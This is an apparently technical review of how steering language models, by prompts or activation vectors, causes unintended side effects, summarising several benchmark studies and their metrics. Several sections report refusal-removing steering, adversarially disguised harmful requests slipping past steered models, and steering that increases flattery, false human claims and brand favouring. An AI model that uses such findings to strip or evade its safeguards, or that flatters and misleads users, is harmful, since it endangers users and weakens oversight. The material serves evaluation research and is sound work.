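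Words such as "slightly" are also a problem, because a model can interpret the request correctly without having seen the scale on which "slightly" means less than 0.2. Chang and colleagues therefore sorted goals and outputs into the ranges that the words stood for before calculating the errors. This ignores small differences within a range, but it still counts an error when the model takes a word to mean a different range. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 set the share of time that architects should spend on innovation. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" more time all produced a median share of 50%. When the prompt gave a current share of 75%, all ten words tested, including "drastically", produced 80%.

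*ColorRef* (2026), which studies instructions such as "somewhat darker", notes that these words have no universal numeric size and chooses them according to the size of change measured for a given model. Without this step, miscalibration partly measures disagreement over what the words mean. Orthogonality does too when a request names several attributes, because reading "slightly" as "moderately" for one of them changes the direction of the whole request.

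Giving a model numbers doesn't necessarily stop it from overshooting. In *GenCtrl* (2026), some small models still overshot badly when given both the requested formality and the formality of their previous attempt. Larger models were better calibrated, but the improvement levelled off at around 4 billion parameters.

Finally, the measures count any unrequested rise in formality as an error, even one that would look natural in human writing.

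### Evidence from newer models

The newest models in the experiments date from the first half of 2025. The project's public code, MLD3's *Measuring the steerability of large language models*, lists Gemma 3, Phi-4 and Mistral 3 as also tested, but no models from 2026. No one appears to have published results from this test on a 2026 model, so the figures of 0.718 and 0.535 shouldn't be applied to current systems. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) notes that systematic tests of interference between attributes are still limited.

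Other rewriting studies show that unwanted changes persist in later models. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave 86 student essays with expert feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns. When the students revised their own essays, most parts of speech changed by less than 5%. The Heylighen-Dewaele score counts adjectives as formal and pronouns as informal, so both of the models' changes would tend to raise it.

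*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 2026 models on how certain a text sounds, an attribute that the four formulas would miss. When the models rewrote scientific findings as news, certainty changed in 46% of cases for GPT-5.4, 56% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 70% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, as rated by a model judge. Larger versions did better in the Claude and Gemini families but not in the GPT family. The figure was 24% for human-written news about the same findings, but those writers did not have the same instructions.

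Belem and colleagues gave five other, mostly smaller models added instructions to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty. The share of changed news rewrites fell from 64% to 42%, and increases in certainty became about as common as decreases. A test that averages signed changes over many texts, as the basic matrix does, could then show almost no spillover even though about two in five texts had changed, because the increases and decreases would cancel out. Steering error and orthogonality avoid this by measuring the size of the error in each text.

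## What large tests of activation steering have found

*Evaluating Feature Steering* (Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues, 2024) was an early large test of the side effects of activation steering, run at Anthropic on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers took 29 features related to social bias from a sparse autoencoder trained on the model, and turned each one up or down. They measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions in which a stereotype can push the model towards one answer, and general ability with two other sets of questions. At strengths between −5 and 5, steering changed the bias scores with little loss of general ability. Outside that range ability fell, sometimes until the model was unusable.

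The features' labels were based on the texts that activated them, and did not reliably predict what steering would do. Steering a feature that was active in discussions of gender bias changed the gender bias score, as expected, but also the age bias score. Steering a feature for neutrality lowered bias in nine social categories at once, which is welcome in practice but is still spillover if the goal is to change only one. Later tests cover more methods and more off-target attributes, mostly on small open models.

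### Entanglement between safety behaviours

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured whether steering one kind of safety-related behaviour changed others, using 18 datasets that covered nine kinds. They steered three main models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) towards five goals: removing refusals, reducing two kinds of hallucination, and reducing explicit and implicit social bias. They then scored each steered model on the behaviours they had not targeted.

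Three of their five methods add a vector to the activations. The other two remove a direction instead. If d is a direction of length 1, removing it means replacing the activation h with

h − (h · d) d

so that the activation no longer varies along d. (One of the two then sets the component along d to a typical baseline value rather than to zero.) For each method, model and goal, Siu and colleagues searched over layers and, for the additive methods, strengths. They discarded settings that changed the next-token probabilities on harmless instructions by more than a fixed amount, and kept whichever remaining setting worked best on validation data.

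All scores run from 0 to 1. Efficacy, which they call effectiveness, is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved:

effectiveness = average of (steered − unsteered) / (1 − unsteered)

Their measure of spillover, entanglement, is the root mean square change over the n datasets for the other behaviours:

entanglement = √( (1/n) Σ (steered − unsteered)² )

Squaring the changes stops a rise in one score from cancelling a fall in another, and gives large changes extra weight. If one of ten scores changes by 30 points and the rest don't change, entanglement is 9.5 points, although the average absolute change is 3.

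The measure treats good and bad changes alike, so Siu and colleagues also split its square into a harmful part and a beneficial part. These were the six largest cross-effects, averaged over models and methods:

| Steering goal | Behaviour affected | Entanglement (points) | Harmful share of squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove refusals | Social behaviours | 12.9 | 99% |
| Remove refusals | Moral judgment | 9.7 | 92% |
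| Reduce hallucination | Moral judgment | 6.9 | 90% |
| Remove refusals | Honesty and factual accuracy | 6.6 | 30% |
| Reduce hallucination | Social behaviours | 4.2 | 62% |
| Reduce bias | Social behaviours | 3.7 | 67% |

The social behaviours are flattering agreement with the user, claiming human traits, favouring a brand, and prolonging the conversation. Entanglement with reasoning was about 1 point for every goal. Of 990 changes, 515 were harmful and 343 beneficial, but the harmful ones were larger and accounted for 84.3% of the sum of squared changes.

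The figure in the first row comes from removing refusals, which disables a safeguard, so it is weak evidence about steering that is meant to make a model safer. Siu and colleagues did not test adding refusals, because adding a refusal vector is known to make models refuse everything. Some of the effect may also be hard to separate from the loss of refusals itself. If an unsteered model avoids flattery or false claims of friendship partly by refusing, a model that no longer refuses will do worse on those tests. The judge for these social behaviours was also less reliable, agreeing with human annotators at a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.71 on average, compared with 0.86 and 0.92 for the judges of factual answers and refusals.

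The spillover also depended on the steering method. Two additive methods reduced unsupported factual claims in Llama, but one also reduced contradictions of a supplied text while the other increased them. This is consistent with the vectors carrying different unintended content. In another experiment, steering improved Llama's moral judgment by up to 21.2%, but two of the methods made the model more biased on both bias measures.

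One remedy is to steer only when it seems necessary. Conditional steering compares the prompt's activations with a reference vector and intervenes only if the two are similar enough. For removing refusals, this was as effective as steering without the filter on next-token probabilities, and its entanglement was close to that of steering with that filter. It worked poorly for bias, because the bias questions were too similar to ordinary instructions for a threshold to separate them. When the goal was to stop Llama contradicting a supplied text, even conditional steering left the model more biased, less moral, and more willing to answer harmful requests.

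### General, control and robust specificity

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides specificity into three kinds, because even a long list of off-target attributes can omit the situations in which they matter. General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it preserves closely related behaviour on ordinary inputs. Robust specificity means that it also preserves this related behaviour when the inputs change, for example because someone is trying to mislead the model.

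Goyal and Daumé applied five steering methods to four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their main case is over-refusal, where a model rejects a harmless request, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play, because it resembles a harmful one. The target is for the model to answer more of these harmless requests. The control behaviour is to keep refusing harmful requests, and the robustness test uses harmful requests in a form designed to get past the model's safeguards.

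In Llama 8B, adding a difference between mean activations raised compliance with harmless requests from 84% to 92% on one dataset and from 43% to 58% on a harder one. The safety score fell from 97% to 93% on openly harmful requests and from 55% to 27% on adversarial versions.

The text of the paper reports such losses as relative drops, while its tables report absolute ones. A fall of 30 points from a baseline of 55% appears in the text as a 55% drop. Across the five methods, the ranges were:

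| Model | Adversarial safety before steering | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop | Change for openly harmful requests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 55% | 19 to 30 | 35% to 55% | −10 to +1 |
| Qwen 7B | 60% | 5 to 18 | 8% to 30% | −3 to +5 |
| Llama 3B | 92% | 8 to 15 | 9% to 16% | −8 to +1 |
| Gemma 2B | 60% | 10 to 16 | 17% to 27% | +4 |

An invented example shows how a steered model can pass tests of the first two kinds of specificity and fail the third. Suppose a model refuses any request that it scores above 5 for apparent harm. It scores the question about the prop knife at 6, an openly harmful request at 9, and a disguised harmful request at 5.5. Steering lowers every score by 2, to 4, 7 and 3.5. The model now answers the harmless question and still refuses the openly harmful one, so efficacy and control specificity both look good. Nothing in this example would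 affect its mathematics or grammar. But the model also answers the disguised request, which it narrowly refused before.

Goyal and Daumé found some evidence for this account in the models' activations. When they reduced the activations to two dimensions, the disguised harmful requests lay much closer to the harmless requests than the openly harmful ones did. This evidence is suggestive at best, because two dimensions leave out most of what a model represents, and Goyal and Daumé did not test whether separating the groups would restore safety.

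The difference-in-means method lowered Llama 8B's adversarial safety by 28 points, whether or not the examples used to build the vector included harmful requests with refusals. Another method, which makes the steering direction partly orthogonal to a direction for genuine refusal, lowered it by 25 points. Adversarial safety sometimes fell even when performance on the target did not improve. One trained vector reduced Llama 8B's compliance with the harder harmless requests by 21 points and its adversarial safety by 19 points.

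The second case concerns hallucination. Steering is meant to make the model follow a supplied text when the text contradicts what the model learned in training. In the control test, the model answers the same questions without a text. In the robustness test, it gets a text on a related topic that doesn't answer the question, such as a sentence about the 1996 basketball champion when the question is about 1994.

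Difference-in-means steering raised Qwen 7B's accuracy on the target from 55% to 80%, and its accuracy without a text barely changed, from 42% to 40%. With an irrelevant text, accuracy fell from 25% to 4% in Qwen and from 46% to 25% in Llama 8B. Both models lost 21 points, but that was 84% of Qwen's accuracy before steering and 46% of Llama's, so Qwen looks much worse than Llama if the drop is measured as a proportion, but equally bad if it is measured in points.

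The examples used for steering may explain this failure. They included texts that the model should follow and questions without any text, but no text that it should ignore. A vector that makes the model copy from any text present would fit these examples just as well as one that makes it trust relevant texts.

The conclusion about the first two kinds of specificity is also slightly too favorable, because it relies mainly on changes not being statistically significant. The same steering against over-refusal that left Llama 8B's safety at 93% lowered its general knowledge score by 7 points. This drop counted as not significant, but it would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points.

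### Curves of efficacy against side effects

Goyal and Daumé picked one steering strength for each method, while Yang and colleagues varied the strength. SteerScope, the test suite by Yang and colleagues, targets 500 concepts and has 15 metrics. One measures efficacy, using a language model to rate from 0 to 2 how clearly a response expresses the target concept. Eleven measure side effects, one measures how well steering carries over to other languages, and two measure how much a method depends on its training examples.

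The eleven side-effect metrics cover fluency, relevance to the user's instruction, knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, instruction following, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, harmful compliance and false refusal. Yang and colleagues divide each change by the metric's range, count deterioration as positive, and take the mean:

composite side effect = (1/11) Σ (deterioration / range of the metric)

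A composite of 0.10 means that the metrics worsened by an average of 10% of their ranges.

They then ran most adjustable methods at 14 strengths on two models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and plotted the composite against efficacy, giving one curve per method. A lower curve is better because it means a lower composite at the same efficacy. For most methods, both the composite and efficacy rose with strength. Methods that learn their intervention by optimisation generally had lower curves than those that only compute a direction from activations.

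Prompting is a single point on this plot, and at every strength tested, there was still no activation method with higher efficacy than prompting that didn't also have more side effects. To check whether this depended on weighting the eleven metrics equally, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. With weights drawn uniformly, the result held in 99.8% of draws for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger. When the weights were concentrated on a few metrics, it held in 89% and 92%. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore find a better method than prompting.

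The strongest competitor to prompting was a method that Heyman and Vandeputte designed to imitate a prompt's effect on activations. On English instructions, it raised the 9B model's concept rating more than the standard prompt did (1.41 compared with 1.08), but it also reduced relevance to the instruction more (0.20 compared with 0.04). A blunter prompt, which told the model to use the concept even if the result made no sense, raised the concept rating by 1.45 and reduced relevance by 0.51. Changing a prompt's wording can therefore also increase both efficacy and side effects, but two wordings give a very incomplete picture of this tradeoff.

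The standard prompts ask the model to bring in a concept even when it is out of place, so some loss of relevance may be part of the task. The same loss would be harder to excuse if the target were formality, which a writer can change while staying on topic.

### The same steering in other languages

Yang and colleagues built the interventions with one set of training data and then gave the models instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For each language, they compared the steered model with the unsteered one, so that a model's weaker Korean would not count as a side effect. These are some of the results for the 2B model, on scales from 0 to 2, with the four other languages averaged:

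| Method | Concept gain: English / others | Relevance loss: English / others | Fluency loss: English / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Imitation of a prompt | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.34 / 0.72 | 0.16 / 0.45 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
| FLAS | 1.06 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.15 / 0.28 |

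HyperSteer uses a second network to generate a steering vector from a description of the concept, and FLAS uses a second network to move the activations in several small steps. With most methods, the concept was about as clear in the other languages as in English, but the side effects were larger. Of the 13 methods that worked well enough in English to compare, 11 reduced relevance more in the other languages than in English, and 9 reduced fluency more.

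Steering to reduce over-refusal had a similar result. It also increased compliance on a second dataset of harmless requests, but it weakened safety on adversarial requests. In both cases, evidence that efficacy generalises would not have established that specificity does too.

The language results come from the ratings of one judge, GPT-4o-mini. In an earlier benchmark that used the same judging instructions, its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.58, about as well as the human raters agreed with one another (0.57). Five people rated 30 texts each for that comparison, which doesn't establish that the judge is equally reliable in Korean.

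### How averages and single strengths mislead

Opposite changes can cancel out when averaged across models, as they can across texts. When Siu and colleagues steered models to stop contradicting a supplied text, Gemma's political answers moved to the left and Llama's to the right. Depending on the model and method, steering against hallucination shifted political answers by as much as 28% to the left or 25% to the right.

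The composite in SteerScope has the same weakness because it lets improvements offset losses. If one of the eleven metrics worsens by 0.3, another improves by 0.3 and the rest stay the same, the composite is 0, while the root mean square of the changes is 0.13. This matters in practice because weak steering along certain concept directions raised the 2B model's accuracy on general knowledge questions. The gains vanished or turned into losses when Yang and colleagues reversed the direction.

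Averaging over methods mixes interventions that worked with ones that had little or no effect. In Llama, the two methods that remove a direction made the model comply with 80% and 65% of harmful validation requests, while none of the three additive methods got above 7%. The reported 12.9 points of entanglement between refusals and social behaviours is an average over all of these methods, so it probably understates the spillover from the ones that succeed. In Gemma, the average leaves out one of the successful methods because none of its settings passed the filter on next-token probabilities.

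A score can also change because the model gives a different kind of answer. Suppose a bias test offers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated continuation, and a model chooses them 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. If steering stops the model from choosing unrelated continuations but leaves the ratio between the other two unchanged, the stereotyped share rises to 57% and the anti-stereotyped share to 43%. If the score is the anti-stereotyped share, it improves even though the model still favors stereotyped continuations over anti-stereotyped ones by the same ratio.

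Siu and colleagues had a related problem with their political questions. In 67% of cases, Llama's written answer was not one of the options. Counting left-leaning answers in the text would have confused a change of opinion with a failure to answer, so they compared the probabilities of the two options instead. This works for measuring political leaning, but the invalid answers are still a defect that a user would notice, and they need a separate column.

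Even a comparison at equal efficacy can mislead if it covers only one level of efficacy. Suppose method A has a composite side effect of 0.02 at an efficacy of 0.5 and 0.20 at an efficacy of 1, while method B has 0.05 and 0.10. A is better for light steering and B for strong steering, but a test at one level would show only one of these results.

The results also depend on how the steering strength was chosen. Goyal and Daumé chose strengths that maximized the gap between compliance with harmless requests and compliance with openly harmful ones. This directly protects control specificity, so it is less surprising that it mostly survived. For its language tests, SteerScope uses the single strength with the best combination of concept expression, relevance and fluency, but that strength could still seriously damage the model's mathematical ability or safety.

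A method can have a high ratio even when its effect is small. Siu and colleagues divide effectiveness by entanglement, but they scale only effectiveness by the room left for improvement. If a bias score rises from 0.90 to 0.92, effectiveness is 0.20, while a change of the same size in an off-target score adds only 0.02 to entanglement. One method had ratios above 7 for reducing bias in two models, although no bias intervention achieved more than 20% of the possible improvement. Similarly, the method that kept the largest share of its overall effect across languages in the 9B model, at 123%, had one of the weakest effects in English.

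### Where the studies disagree, and how far small models limit them

The studies differ on whether steering harms general ability. Siu and colleagues found reasoning almost untouched, and Goyal and Daumé found only occasional losses, while side effects in SteerScope grew steadily with strength. Much of this difference probably arises because the first two studies chose their settings with a filter or a balancing rule. When Siu and colleagues dropped their filter, entanglement often more than doubled. Their result therefore supports the claim that it is possible to steer without harming reasoning, but not the stronger claim that steering doesn't harm it. Anthropic's range of −5 to 5 is consistent with this explanation.

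Directions computed as a difference in means were among the best methods in SteeringSafety, where the successful versions removed the direction, but among the less favourable in SteerScope, which added it. When Siu and colleagues added such a direction to Llama, it had almost no effect on refusals. The comparison groups also differed, since SteeringSafety included neither prompting nor vectors trained on the output text. These results are compatible with difference-in-means directions being good for removing a behaviour such as refusal and poor for adding a concept.

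In SteeringSafety, steering on hallucination changed refusals by an average of only 0.8 points. This average may understate the side effects, because SteeringSafety mostly scored ordinary inputs. Goyal and Daumé's results suggest that an intervention can leave related behaviour intact on ordinary inputs but damage it on misleading ones.

All three recent studies used models with at most 9 billion parameters, and the results seem to change with size even within that range. Siu and colleagues describe the ranking of methods as stable across three sizes of Qwen, and the same method was best at reducing bias at each size. But another method's ratio of effectiveness to entanglement on bias rose from −2.75 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.54 at 3 billion and 6.88 at 7 billion. In SteerScope, FLAS kept 44% of its concept gain in other languages on the 2B model and 88% on the 9B model.

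Prompting may gain more from model size than activation steering does, because larger models follow instructions better, but two models from one family are too few to confirm this. The tests also don't show how steering at every token would affect several pages of reasoning. Siu and colleagues allowed at most 64 tokens per answer, with no reasoning beforehand, and SteerScope's concept ratings used responses of up to 128 tokens.

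## Comparing steered text with text that occurs naturally

The large tests of activation steering compared each steered model with the same model unsteered and counted any difference in an off-target attribute as a side effect. This standard is demanding for the many pairs of attributes that naturally vary together. For example, more formal texts are usually harder to read, whoever writes them. A test of steering toward formality could also check whether the steered text is harder to read than formal texts normally are, or harder than a careful editor would make it. The same intervention can meet one of these standards and fail another.

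### Three standards of comparison

The strictest standard is that the other attributes don't change at all. This is what "change only the formality" literally means, and testing it requires only steered and unsteered outputs. But the standard can be impossible to meet, because some attributes depend on each other by definition, and meeting it can also produce odd text. The three sentences about the cat became harder to read without becoming more formal only because commas replaced their full stops, which few editors would allow.

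Under a looser standard, the other attributes may change as much as they usually do alongside the target in natural text. Readers may find an essay with a lawyer's vocabulary and a child's sentences strange. If a text steered to be more formal should pass for human writing, its difficulty should rise about as much as it does in formal human texts. But natural correlations include the effects of confounders. In Hu and Li's biographies, for example, steering that turned a man into a woman and also an architect into a nurse would meet this standard, although it is the kind of spillover that people most want to avoid.

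Researchers can also compare steering with edits by people who were asked to change only the target attribute. A good edit is the closest practical approximation to the counterfactual text, and it shows how much spillover a skilled writer can avoid. But editing is expensive, and editors disagree and make unintended changes of their own. Their average spillover is therefore a benchmark that a model can do better than. For example, if editors unintentionally make a text 0.2 standard deviations harder to read and a model makes it only 0.1 harder, the model has done better.

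Here is an invented example. Human texts that are one standard deviation more formal are on average 0.5 standard deviations harder to read. Part of this comes from genre, since contracts are both more formal and harder than phone messages, and within a single genre the figure is 0.3. Editors who raise formality by one standard deviation raise difficulty by 0.2. Three steering methods all raise formality by one standard deviation, but they raise difficulty by 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The last three columns show how far each method is above or below each standard:

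| Standard | Expected change in difficulty | Method at 0.7 | Method at 0.4 | Method at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | 0 |
| All natural texts | 0.5 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Natural texts of the same genre | 0.3 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Human editors | 0.2 | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

The method at 0.7 makes texts too hard by every standard, but the excess ranges from 0.2 to 0.7, so studies of the same outputs could report mild or severe spillover depending on the standard they use. The method at 0.4 makes texts slightly too hard for their genre but slightly too easy for formal texts in general. The method at 0 meets the no-change standard exactly, but its texts don't match natural text.

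The natural figure for a single genre is usually more relevant than the one for all texts, because someone who wants a more formal email still wants an email. Both figures are also estimates. If the standard error is 0.06 for the effect of steering and 0.08 for the natural figure, it is 0.10 for the difference between them. The excess of 0.2 over the figure for all natural texts then has a 90% interval from about 0.04 to 0.36, which is too wide to pass or clearly fail an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2. It therefore makes sense to report the raw change first, with the natural and human figures next to it, because readers can do the subtraction themselves but can't recover the raw change from a pass-or-fail verdict.

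### No change is not the same as zero

Two outputs for the same prompt differ even without steering, because the program draws tokens at random. If the difficulty of such outputs varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, two of them will differ by 0.56 on average. Averaging over many prompts cancels out signed changes but not absolute ones, so an average absolute change of 0.56 in steered outputs would not be evidence of spillover.

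Tests that edit a text need a similar baseline. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 multiple-choice questions about patients, changing only the patient's gender. The model changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. This doesn't by itself show gender bias, because the model also changed its answer in 14.1% of cases when they kept the gender the same and reworded one sentence. They therefore argue for comparing an edit with a rewording that changes a similar share of the tokens.

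They then repeated an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to gender and writing style. With rewording as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level. The method can still find real effects, since it clearly detected gender bias when a model guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

The gender result doesn't show that the two kinds of edit have equal effects. The difference was 0.8 points across 919 questions, and a rough calculation that ignores the pairing gives a margin of error of about three points. Even if both kinds of edit changed answers equally often, changing gender might always push the answer one way while rewording pushed it both ways. For this reason, Yang, Levy and colleagues recommend a regression on the direction of the edit. They also recommend comparing answer probabilities, because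 a probability can fall from 0.95 to 0.85 without changing the answer.

In a rewriting experiment, the baseline is the model's output when the prompt asks only for a rewrite. For activation steering, it is a second unsteered output for the same prompt.

### Matching steered outputs with natural ones

To use natural text as the standard, a researcher compares each steered output with natural texts that have about the same formality and respond to the same prompt, or at least cover the same topic. These can be human texts or outputs from the unsteered model that happen to be more formal than usual. Unsteered outputs are often the better choice, because model-written text differs from human text in many ways unrelated to steering.

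A researcher should not match on any attribute that steering might have changed by accident. For example, choosing natural texts of the same length as the steered ones would hide any change in length that steering caused. For the same reason, a researcher matching on topic should use the topic of the prompt rather than that of the steered output.

The more strongly text is steered, the fewer natural texts match it. If formality scores follow a bell curve, about 23 of 1,000 unsteered outputs score more than two standard deviations above average, but only one or two score more than three above. Matches are also scarce when a request runs against the natural correlation between attributes, because few natural texts are both very formal and very easy to read. Without matches, natural text can't be used to estimate how much spillover to expect.

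Errors in the formality score can also make spillover appear where there is none. Suppose a fifth of the variance in the scores is random error. Unsteered outputs that score 2 then have a true average of about 1.6, because selecting high scores favors outputs whose errors raised them. Outputs that steering has moved to an average score of 2 have a true average of 2, so they will seem too hard to read for their formality when compared with the unsteered ones. A second scorer with independent errors can reveal the mismatch, because it will give the unsteered matches lower scores on average than the steered outputs.

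Once the texts are matched, the simplest test is to compare averages, such as average difficulty. But averages can agree even when the relations between attributes differ. For example, the long steered texts might all be hard, while length and difficulty are unrelated in the natural texts. Comparing correlations would reveal this, but it wouldn't detect a method that makes every text equally formal by using the same few stock phrases. Some tests therefore compare whole distributions.

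### What a detectable difference implies

A classifier two-sample test measures how well a classifier can distinguish steered texts from natural ones. The researcher trains the classifier on some of the texts and measures its accuracy on the rest, with no prompt appearing in both parts. If the two distributions are the same, the classifier can do no better than chance. With 400 test texts, half of them steered, chance accuracy is 50% with a standard error of 2.5 points, so accuracy above about 54% is significant at the 5% level.

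MAUVE, a measure from 2021, needs no such training. It uses a language model to turn each text into a vector, groups the vectors into clusters, and calculates what share of each collection falls into each cluster. If P and Q are the two sets of shares, it forms mixtures

R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

for many values of λ between 0 and 1, and measures how far P and Q each diverge from R. The results form a curve, and the area under it is the score, from near 0 for collections with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. The score depends on the language model, the number of clusters and the number of texts, so it means little without a baseline, such as the score for two sets of unsteered outputs.

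If a classifier can distinguish steered text from the matched natural text, steering has left a difference that the matching doesn't account for. The classifier's accuracy also sets a lower limit on the size of that difference. The best possible classifier has an accuracy of (1 + d)/2, where d is the share of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions equal. An accuracy of 60% therefore implies that d is at least 20%, ignoring sampling error.

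A classifier may distinguish steered text from natural text by a difference that no reader would notice or care about. For example, if steering added a comma after every "however", a classifier could be right about every text that contains the word. It could also be detecting an imperfect match on formality, the target attribute, rather than a change in an off-target one. Training the classifier on attribute scores instead of the text helps, because it can then detect only differences that somebody chose to measure. A comparison with human text should also test the classifier on the model's unsteered writing, which it may distinguish from human text just as easily.

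Accuracy near 50% is also ambiguous, because the classifier may be weak or the sample small. To find out, a researcher can make some of the natural texts slightly harder by hand and test whether the classifier notices. (Researchers ask similar questions about activations, by measuring how far steering moves them from natural ones.)

### Pairs of texts that people have edited

The best-known collection of human-edited pairs, *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), comes from research on explaining classifiers. It started with 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote them to change what the review said about one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) while keeping everything else the same. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The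 originals and edits total 15,089 texts. Five other workers labelled each aspect as positive, negative or unknown, and five rated each text overall from one to five stars.

For 99% of the edits, most labellers agreed that the aspect now had the intended value. Changing the food from negative to positive raised people's overall rating by an average of 1.84 stars, and the same change to the service raised it by 0.98. These changes give a standard for judging a model. A sentiment classifier's rating rose by about as much as people's for the food edits (1.90 stars), but by about 45% more for the service edits (1.42 stars).

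The two texts in each comparison pair in this collection differ in the label for only one of the four aspects, but they didn't have to match in length, formality or difficulty. Removing all mention of the food, for example, will usually shorten a review. The amount of rewriting also varied widely, with one group of edits changing about a quarter of the text and another about three quarters. The pairs are therefore good evidence about how opinions on food affect a rating, but not about crosstalk between formality and length.

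The human edits also provide a test of matching. As a baseline, Abraham and colleagues replaced each edited review with an unedited one that had the same four aspect labels according to a classifier. This predicted the effect of the edits on the sentiment classifier better than almost all of the more elaborate explanation methods did. Matching also takes less work than editing. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) got 19,684 training pairs from the human edits and 74,574 by sampling matching reviews. But the four aspects largely determine a restaurant's rating, so matching on them controls for most of what affects it. Nobody has such a short list of attributes to match on for formality or difficulty. *LIBERTy* (2026) compares matching, edits by language models and the removal of concepts from activations on newer benchmark data.

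Because human edits are expensive, many researchers have a language model make them instead. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls ideal counterfactual answers intractable and trains on model-written approximations. These edits are hard to check. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) changes the tone of companies' calls with investors, then has another instance of the same model score confidence and sentiment and flag invented figures. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses two judges to rate 50 pairs on how well each rewrite changes one feature and preserves the rest, but one of the judges also wrote the rewrites. A model that misses an unintended change while rewriting may also miss it while judging.

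Even careful edits can produce text that is unlikely to occur naturally. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) found that its edits moved the text off-distribution by about 1.2 nats per token, making each token about a third as probable on average. When the analysis covered only the third of cases with the smallest differences in fluency, one of the paper's two main effects was no longer significant.

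### Replaying the model's random choices

One can get a counterfactual for a model's own output without an editor by asking what the steered model would have written if every random draw had come out the same. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, do this using a different but equivalent description of sampling. Instead of drawing a token from the softmax probabilities, one can add independent random noise to each token's logit and pick the token with the highest total. If the noise has a Gumbel distribution, which can be generated by computing −log(−log u) for a number u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, each token is picked with exactly its softmax probability.

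Suppose the logits are 2.0 for "buy" and 1.0 for "purchase", and the noise added to them is 0.3 and 0.8. The totals are 2.3 and 1.8, so the model writes "buy". If steering towards formality adds 0.4 to the logit of "purchase", its total is 2.2 and the model still writes "buy". If steering adds 0.6, the total is 2.4 and the model writes "purchase". When the noise is held fixed and steering leaves the logits unchanged, the word stays the same, whereas two independent draws from the unsteered model would give different words 39% of the time.

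For a sentence that already exists, nobody knows what the noise was, so the method has to infer it:

1. Run the original model over the sentence and record the logits at each position.
2. At each position, draw a winning total for the token that actually appears. It comes from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated logits.
3. Draw a total for every other token from its own Gumbel distribution, allowing only values below the winning total. Subtract the logits from all the totals to get the noise.
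4. Run the altered model from the same prompt, adding the same noise to its logits and picking the highest total each time.
5. Compare the new sentence with the old one.

Many sets of noise values could have produced the same sentence, so the result is only one sample from the possible counterfactuals.

Ravfogel and colleagues applied this to sentences that should not have changed at all. They took the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, had GPT2-XL or an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model continue them for up to 25 tokens, and generated the counterfactuals under several interventions. As a measure of distance, they recorded how much of the original sentence the new one shared before the first difference. They also compared the meanings of the two sentences by the cosine similarity of their vectors in a separate text encoder:

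| Intervention | Shared beginning | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge editing, two facts | about 50% | 0.976 and 0.986 |
| Steering towards honesty or female gender | about 30% | 0.863 to 0.873 |
| Instruction tuning | about 24% | 0.870 |

The knowledge edits changed GPT2-XL's weights so that the model would place the Louvre in Rome or koalas in New Zealand. After the koala edit, the model wrote that a species native to Mexico and Central America was native to Switzerland and Italy. Gender steering on GPT2-XL also had a similarity of 0.863, so different models don't fully explain the gap between knowledge editing and steering.

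Measuring the shared beginning of two sentences exaggerates some changes, because everything after the first changed word counts as different. In one pair, "nodding goosefoot" became "leafy goosefoot" and the text then continued as before. More often, one changed word leads to others, because each token depends on the earlier ones. The measure also doesn't show which attributes changed, so a full test would score both sentences for formality, difficulty and the other attributes.

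The knowledge edits were not very effective either. On 75 sentences that did mention the Louvre and Paris, the Louvre edit moved the museum to Rome in only 54.6% of cases. Gender steering was similarly effective. Steering 500 men's biographies towards female gave new versions that used only female pronouns in 52.2% of cases. Some new versions also changed the person's work, as when a professor of marketing and entrepreneurship became a professor of early childhood education. The steering may have picked up an association between women and early childhood education from the biographies used to build it, or the model may have changed the subject taught because it had just written "she". Forcing "she" into the text and letting the unsteered model continue with the same noise would help distinguish these explanations.

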